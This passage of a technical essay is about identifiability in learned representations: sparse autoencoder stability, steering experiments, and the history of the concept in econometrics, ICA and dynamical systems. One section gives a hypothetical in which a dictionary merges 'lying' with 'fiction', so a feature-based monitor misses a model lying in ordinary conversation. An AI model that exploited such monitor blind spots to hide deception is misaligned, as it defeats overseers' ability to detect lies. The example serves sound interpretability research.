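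Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation. They built vectors with 32 coordinates from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a direction learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The spark condition explains why. Two features in the plane can add up to the same vector as many other pairs, so the data don't determine which pair was active. The runs still agreed on the plane far better than chance, which meets a weaker criterion of agreement defined by Shi and colleagues but not a stronger one.

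GPT-2 is a much less clear case than the simulation. Its unstable features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so the "subspace" is more than half of the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way. Where features do, a researcher could describe the subspace as a whole instead of naming each direction in it.

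### Dictionaries with known answers

To test correctness, researchers need to know the true features. So Song and colleagues generated vectors from random dictionaries, trained TopK autoencoders on them, and compared the learned directions with the true ones and with those from other runs, scoring a perfect match as 1.

| True features | Learned features | Match with the truth | Match between runs |
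|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, the runs match the truth better than they match each other. This doesn't contradict the theorem that recovery implies agreement, because the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 of the 160 learned features. The other 80 have no true counterpart and can differ from run to run. A dictionary can therefore contain nearly all the right features along with many arbitrary ones.

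Song and colleagues conclude that agreement between runs is a practical substitute for comparison with the true features. That is reasonable for their simulations, in which the vectors really were sparse sums of fixed directions. It is less safe for language models, where nobody knows whether the vectors have this structure. Even in the simulations, recovery depended on $k$. It was best when $k$ equalled the true number of active features, and Song and colleagues warn that a smaller $k$ may give "consistent but incomplete feature recovery".

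### Four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested correctness inside real language models. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could correlate two of the labels, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the vectors that Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B produced for these sentences.

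Most features carried information about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Simple classifiers typically needed about ten features to reach their best performance on a concept. Extra coordinates can inflate disentanglement scores, so the high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Classifiers trained directly on the labels found the concepts much better than the autoencoders did, unless the labels were almost perfectly correlated.

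The researchers then tested what the features do by taking the feature that correlated most strongly with each value of a concept, such as "science", and setting it to five times its highest normal activation. They used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. The selectivity score is the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all the other concepts. The table gives the average score, with the best feature's score in brackets, for training data in which the correlation was only 0.1.

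| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| TopK | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| SSAE (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A score of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine values of other concepts, so each unintended change averages about half the size of the intended one. Using such a feature to make a text more positive may also change its tense or subject.

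The features did not interfere with one another. Changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more). Each feature had its own side effects.

Five times the normal maximum is an extreme setting and may have increased the side effects. The test was also narrow, covering only four concepts in artificial sentences. Even so, the experiment shows that a feature can follow one concept closely in the data without giving separate control over it. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work by Arad and colleagues, who found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

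### Errors that every run shares

Retraining can't reveal an error that is built into the loss or the data. For example, reconstruction alone can't separate two true features that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Suppose a model has one direction for lying and another, perpendicular to it, for fiction. In the researchers' texts, characters lie only in stories, and every story contains a lie, so both directions are always active together with strength 1. A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction rebuilds these vectors perfectly, at an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single feature halfway between the two directions also rebuilds them perfectly, but its activation and penalty are both only 1.41, so every run that reaches the minimum learns the merged feature.

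The merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true direction for lying, so it would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even if someone could compare the two. Its description might well be "characters who lie", and it would be the same for every seed.

Suppose a company uses this feature to monitor the model, and the model lies in an ordinary conversation. Only the direction for lying is active. If the encoder reads along the merged direction, the feature's activation is 0.71, half its usual value, and an alarm set at 1 does not go off. Fifty more dictionaries trained on the same texts would all miss the lie in the same way. Adding texts in which people lie outside fiction, or tell stories that contain no lies, could lead the autoencoder to separate the two directions.

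## Are these really two properties, and is there one ground truth to recover?

Statistical and structural identifiability are different properties. If every run learns a dictionary that merges lying with fiction, the dictionary is statistically identifiable, but it misses the directions the language model uses. Structural identifiability has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen what the representation should match, and there may be several correct choices. Researchers have called both properties "identifiability" partly for historical reasons.

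### How one word came to cover both

In statistics, the textbook definition (different parameter values always give different distributions of data) doesn't require the model to be true.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference in economics into two steps. One goes from the observations to their joint distribution, and the other from that distribution to the equations that describe how people behave. Koopmans called the second step the identification problem, and more data help only with the first.

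Koopmans and Reiersol's *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950) extended the idea to other sciences. They defined a structure as a distribution of unobserved variables together with the rule that turns them into observations, which machine-learning researchers now call a data-generating process. A model is a set of structures, and it identifies a structure if no other structure in the set gives the same distribution of observations.

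Their first example has two quantities related by a straight line, $\eta_2 = \alpha + \beta\eta_1$. We observe each of them only with an error, and the two errors have a joint normal distribution. If $\eta_1$ is normal too, the data don't determine even the sign of the slope β. Suppose both observed variables have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Both rows of this table fit perfectly:

| Slope β | Variance of $\eta_1$ | Variance of each error | Covariance of the errors |
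|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

If $\eta_1$ has a skewed distribution, the ambiguity disappears, because normal errors have no skew. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the observed variables, shifted to mean zero. The average of $y_1^2 y_2$ divided by the average of $y_1^3$ is then exactly β. ICA also relies on non-Gaussian variables, for much the same reason.

Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 condition for identifiability is nearly the textbook one, with structures in place of parameter values. They added the hypothesis that the model contains the structure that generated the data. That hypothesis lets us conclude that the only structure that fits is the true one, rather than just the only one in the model that fits. Nelson and colleagues present the 1950 and textbook definitions as different and write that Koopmans and Reiersøl acknowledged this, but the two were contrasting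 a structure with a distribution of observations.

The same hypothesis connects the two meanings in ICA. Nelson and colleagues point out that the main theorem in Comon's 1994 paper is about agreement. If the same data can be written in two ways as a linear mixture of independent variables, of which at most one is Gaussian, the variables in the two mixtures differ only in order and scale (including sign). If such a mixture generated the data, it can be one of the two, so any other such mixture that fits the data recovers the true variables up to order and scale.

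ICA researchers also began to call hidden variables identifiable, although the textbook definition covers only parameters, such as the matrix that mixes the sources. Without noise, inverting the matrix gives the sources, so it seemed natural to call them identifiable too. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this a slight abuse of terminology. In nonlinear ICA, the identifiable VAE also relies on a well-specified model to get both statistical and structural identifiability from one theorem.

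### Another meaning of "structural"

Researchers who model systems that change over time use "structural identifiability" in a third sense. Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, asked how much one can learn about the inside of a system from its inputs and outputs. By "structure" they meant the model's equations.

Suppose the kidneys remove a drug from the blood at rate $k_1$ and the liver removes it at rate $k_2$. The concentration $c$ then follows

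$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -(k_1 + k_2)\,c$$

Rates of 0.1 and 0.3 per hour give the same curve as rates of 0.2 and 0.2. Even perfect measurements of the blood reveal only the sum, so the two rates are structurally unidentifiable. Measuring the drug in the urine as well would separate them.

The opposite of structural identifiability in this field is practical identifiability, which concerns what one can learn from a limited number of noisy measurements. *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori* (2025) explains that a structural analysis gives a yes-or-no answer, while a practical one typically gives a confidence interval.

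This kind of structural identifiability is closer to what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, since both concern whether ideal data leave only one answer within a given model. Conversely, an encyclopedia entry called *Statistical Identifiability* describes the economists' problem, in which different structures generate the same distribution of observations.

| Term | Where it is common | Question |
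|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Statistics | Do different parameter values always give different distributions? |
| Identification of a structure | Econometrics | Could only one structure in the model have generated this distribution? |
| Structural identifiability | Dynamical systems | Would perfect measurements determine the parameters? |
| Practical identifiability | Dynamical systems | Do the available measurements determine them precisely enough? |
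| Statistical identifiability | Nelson and colleagues | Do all optimally trained encoders agree? |
| Structural identifiability | Nelson and colleagues | Do they all match the specified factors? |

### A unique answer to the wrong question

Economists had a practical reason to separate uniqueness from correctness. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, distinguish three things that people may mean when they say that they have identified something: the answer is unique, it corresponds to reality, and they have interpreted it correctly. Their example is a market in which supply and demand together set the price $p$ and the quantity $q$. In a simple version,

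$$p = q + v_1 \;\;\text{(supply)}, \qquad q = -p + v_2 \;\;\text{(demand)}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent random disturbances. With the price on the vertical axis, the supply curve has a slope of 1 and the demand curve a slope of −1. If we regress the price on the quantity with unlimited data, the slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v_2) - \mathrm{Var}(v_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(v_2) + \mathrm{Var}(v_1)}$$

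If demand has a variance of 3 and supply a variance of 1, everyone who runs this regression gets 0.5. Neither curve has this slope, but an economist might mistake it for the slope of the supply curve because it is positive.

As long as the market stays the same, the regression still gives the best linear prediction of price from quantity. Koopmans and Reiersol make the general point that prediction doesn't require knowing the structure if the structure doesn't change. But suppose the variance of demand falls from 3 to 1. The regression slope drops to zero, although both curves keep the same slopes. Someone who knew the two curves could have predicted this drop, but the regression alone would not have been enough.

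Statistical and structural identifiability have different uses. A laboratory that wants to reuse its feature descriptions after retraining a model needs the representations from different runs to agree. To predict what happens when one underlying factor changes and the others don't, it needs a representation that recovers those factors. The two properties also require different assumptions and evidence, because only structural identifiability involves the underlying factors.

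A masked autoencoder could be statistically identifiable without being structurally identifiable. Suppose the visible part of an image shows the left edge of a white square but not the right edge. With squared error, the best reconstruction is the average of all the squares that fit, which is bright near the left edge and fades towards the right. Every optimal run produces the same fade. If the decoders barely distort distances, the representations should be nearly the same across runs too, but none of them can contain the square's size, because the visible patches don't show it. Nelson and colleagues say this kind of case is possible, but they don't prove or test that it occurs.

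The two properties aren't independent, because one implies the other. Reizinger and colleagues drew the distinction between them in an appendix to their 2025 position paper, before Nelson and colleagues, who describe their own paper as the first to make it clear. Reizinger and colleagues call agreement between trained models "relative identifiability" and agreement with the ground truth "absolute identifiability". Unlike statistical identifiability, relative identifiability allows the two models to have different designs, so it could cover comparisons between vision and language models.

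### If the model is true

An ICA researcher could reply that the distinction adds little. ICA theorems assume a well-specified model, and under that assumption agreement and recovery coincide. Reizinger and colleagues note that absolute identifiability is the more common notion in the ICA literature.

This is a fair description of the theorems. When someone applies them to real data, though, the conclusion is only as well supported as the assumption, so it matters whether the data could have shown the assumption to be false. Koopmans and Reiersol call an assumption "observationally restrictive" if it rules out some distributions of observations that the rest of the model allows. Data can count against such an assumption, and they give it some support if they don't, but they can't support an assumption that rules out no distributions.

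Linear ICA is restrictive in this sense. In the earlier example where all pairs of left and right edges were equally common, the pairs filled a triangle. A linear mixture of two independent variables that each range over an interval fills a parallelogram, so a researcher who plotted the edges would see that linear ICA was the wrong model. But if the mixture can be any nonlinear function, Darmois's construction turns these edges, and practically any other data, into independent coordinates. The researcher could then never tell from the data that the assumption of independent factors was false.

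Neural networks are flexible enough that this is often the case, so it helps to report which conclusions depend on the model being true, even if the proof assumes it throughout.

### Every stable representation identifies itself

Nelson and colleagues say that a masked autoencoder may structurally identify an approximation to the true process, much as a misspecified linear regression identifies the nearest linear function. One could object that any stable representation then structurally identifies its own output.

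The objection holds even under the formal definition. If an encoder gives the same outputs in every run on a finite collection of images, we can call those outputs the factors. We can then generate the data by drawing an output as often as the encoder produces it, and drawing one of the images with that output in proportion to how common each image is. This process reproduces the data exactly. Each image can come from only one value of these factors, which is therefore also the most likely value, and every run recovers it with no error.

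The construction works whatever the encoder computes. If runs agree only up to a group of transformations, we can use the output of any one run as the factors. So if structural identifiability meant only that all runs recover *some* factors, it would be the same as exact statistical identifiability.

The two properties differ only if we specify the target independently of the encoder, so that an optimal encoder could fail to recover it. The width of a white square is such a target, because we can measure it with a ruler. The nearest linear function is not, at least when "nearest" means having the smallest squared error, because it is then the minimiser of the loss, and every run that reaches the minimum recovers it.

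Absolute identifiability is stricter here. Nelson and colleagues say the misspecified regression doesn't have it, because the process that generated the data doesn't match the model. Their definition of structural identifiability deliberately drops the requirement that the model contain the true structure. It therefore covers more cases, but a claim of structural identifiability means little until we know the target.

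Choosing the assumptions to suit the answer would have a similar effect. Hendry and colleagues point out that enough arbitrary restrictions can always make an answer unique. They compare this to identifying an approaching Mini as a Rolls-Royce by making false claims about its size and shape. Requiring every run to start from the right edge of the white squares is a restriction of this kind, unless we have reason to think the drawing program worked that way. Koopmans and Reiersol thought "scientific honesty" required researchers to base a model on prior knowledge, and possibly on simplicity, but not on a wish to make the interesting quantities identifiable.

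### Several correct descriptions of one circuit

Even a target chosen in advance may not be the only correct one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Two laws connect them:

$$R = R_0\big(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at the reference temperature $T_0$, and α depends on the material. Because of these laws, only two of the four quantities can vary freely. The table shows four states of a circuit with a resistance of 100 ohms at 20 °C and an α of 0.004 per degree.

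| Temperature (°C) | Current (A) | Resistance (ohms) | Voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 45 | 0.1 | 110 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| 45 | 0.2 | 110 | 22 |

An encoder that outputs temperature and current captures everything about the circuit, and so does one that outputs resistance and voltage. But no linear map turns one representation into the other. Raising the current from 0.1 to 0.2 amps adds 10 volts when the resistor is cool and 11 volts when it is warm, whereas a linear map would add the same amount at both temperatures.

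Not every pair of these quantities determines the others. Temperature and resistance together give no information about the current, because each can be calculated from the other. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone.

This limits what we can infer from disagreement between encoders. If two encoders differ by more than a linear map, at least one of them fails to recover temperature and current up to a linear map. Both may still represent the circuit correctly, because the theorem that rules out recovery when runs disagree applies to one fixed list of factors, and this circuit has at least two good lists.

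Requiring the factors to be independent doesn't settle which ones are the real factors either. If a technician sets the temperature and the current separately, those two will be independent, but if the power supply fixes the voltage instead, temperature and voltage will be. The choice of factors then depends on how someone operates the circuit, not on which quantities are more real.

A change in the system can sometimes show which description is more useful. If the technician replaces the resistor with one made of a different material, $V = IR$ still holds, but the relation between temperature and resistance changes. The old formula for calculating voltage from temperature and current therefore no longer gives the correct result.

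Hendry and colleagues describe a real example from British economic statistics. Economists had predicted how much money people would hold in cash and current accounts partly from the interest rate on competing savings. After legislation in 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, the rate on them rose from zero to nearly the competing rate of about 12% within 18 months, and the forecasts failed badly. When economists instead used the difference between the two rates, which is the interest people give up by keeping money in a current account, the model forecast well again with the same estimated parameters. Until current accounts paid interest, the competing rate and the difference were equal, so no amount of earlier data could have distinguished them.

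Hendry and colleagues define structure partly by what stays constant when other things change. They add that no description survives every possible change, so one has to say which changes matter. A similar choice arises when networks are trained on pairs of altered images. If training treats a red car and a grey copy of it as the same, the network may discard colour, while a network trained only on cropped copies may keep it. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that different sets of alterations may lead to different "Platonic ideals", even from the same photographs.

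Structural identifiability is still meaningful, because whether an encoder recovers temperature and current up to a linear map has a definite answer, and so does the same question about resistance and voltage. But an encoder's failure to match one list of factors doesn't show that it has missed the truth, and anyone who claims to have found "the" true factors needs to argue for preferring their list.

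### Perfect training and real training

Both definitions assume perfect training on unlimited data, but in practice the sample, the optimiser and the starting weights all affect how similar two runs are.

The position paper by Reizinger and colleagues proposes a wider theory to deal with this, which they call Singular Identifiability Theory. The name refers to singular learning theory, which extended statistical learning theory to cover, among other things, the symmetries of neural networks. They focus on self-supervised learning, where models learn from data without human labels, and list gaps between theory and practice. These are some of the main ones:

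- **Sample size:** They find almost no identifiability results for finite samples. In practice it is also hard to separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data.
- **Training time:** The loss can level off before the network has learned a good representation, and existing theory doesn't consider how fast different methods learn.
- **Starting weights and design:** Practitioners know which choices work well, but identifiability theory mostly ignores them.
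- **Lost factors:** Networks often drop some information in their last layers, so an earlier layer can be more useful. Conversely, large networks trained for long enough sometimes learn factors that no theorem covers.
- **Realistic assumptions:** Theorists should check their assumed data-generating processes against observations, instead of choosing them only because they make a proof possible.

This is a research programme, and Reizinger and colleagues call it an umbrella term for a future theory. One of their questions was whether methods that don't contrast related examples with unrelated ones could have identifiability guarantees. Klindt and colleagues' theorem on LeJEPA provides one, along with an error bound for training that stops short of the minimum. Two of its three authors also worked on the position paper. The theorem still assumes Gaussian factors that all change at the same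 rate, so it does less to meet the demand for realistic assumptions.

Taking training into account wouldn't merge the two properties. One could fix the whole training procedure, including the optimiser, the sample size and the way of choosing starting weights, and then ask how often its runs agree and how often they recover the factors. Frequent recovery would still imply frequent agreement. Suppose at least 95% of runs recover the factors up to a rigid motion with an error of at most 0.1. If we pick two runs independently, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, so at least 90% of pairs must agree to within 0.2.

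Learned representations can be formally identifiable but disagree in practice, or the reverse. Nearly optimal classifiers can have unrelated representations even if the optimal ones would match. Without weight decay, a linear autoencoder's minimisers can disagree about distances, but runs that start from very small weights nearly agree. In dynamical systems, no real measurements can determine a parameter that the equations leave undetermined, as *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for DCE-MRI* (2024) explains. With neural networks, however, the training procedure can determine which solution is reached when the data don't distinguish between them.

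This also weakens the argument from agreement to recovery. Under the formal definitions, if all minimisers agree and one is correct, they are all correct. With real runs, a correct one could be a rare exception. If 99 of every 100 runs find the same wrong axes and one finds the right ones, about 98% of pairs agree and the procedure can find a correct solution, but a typical run is still wrong.
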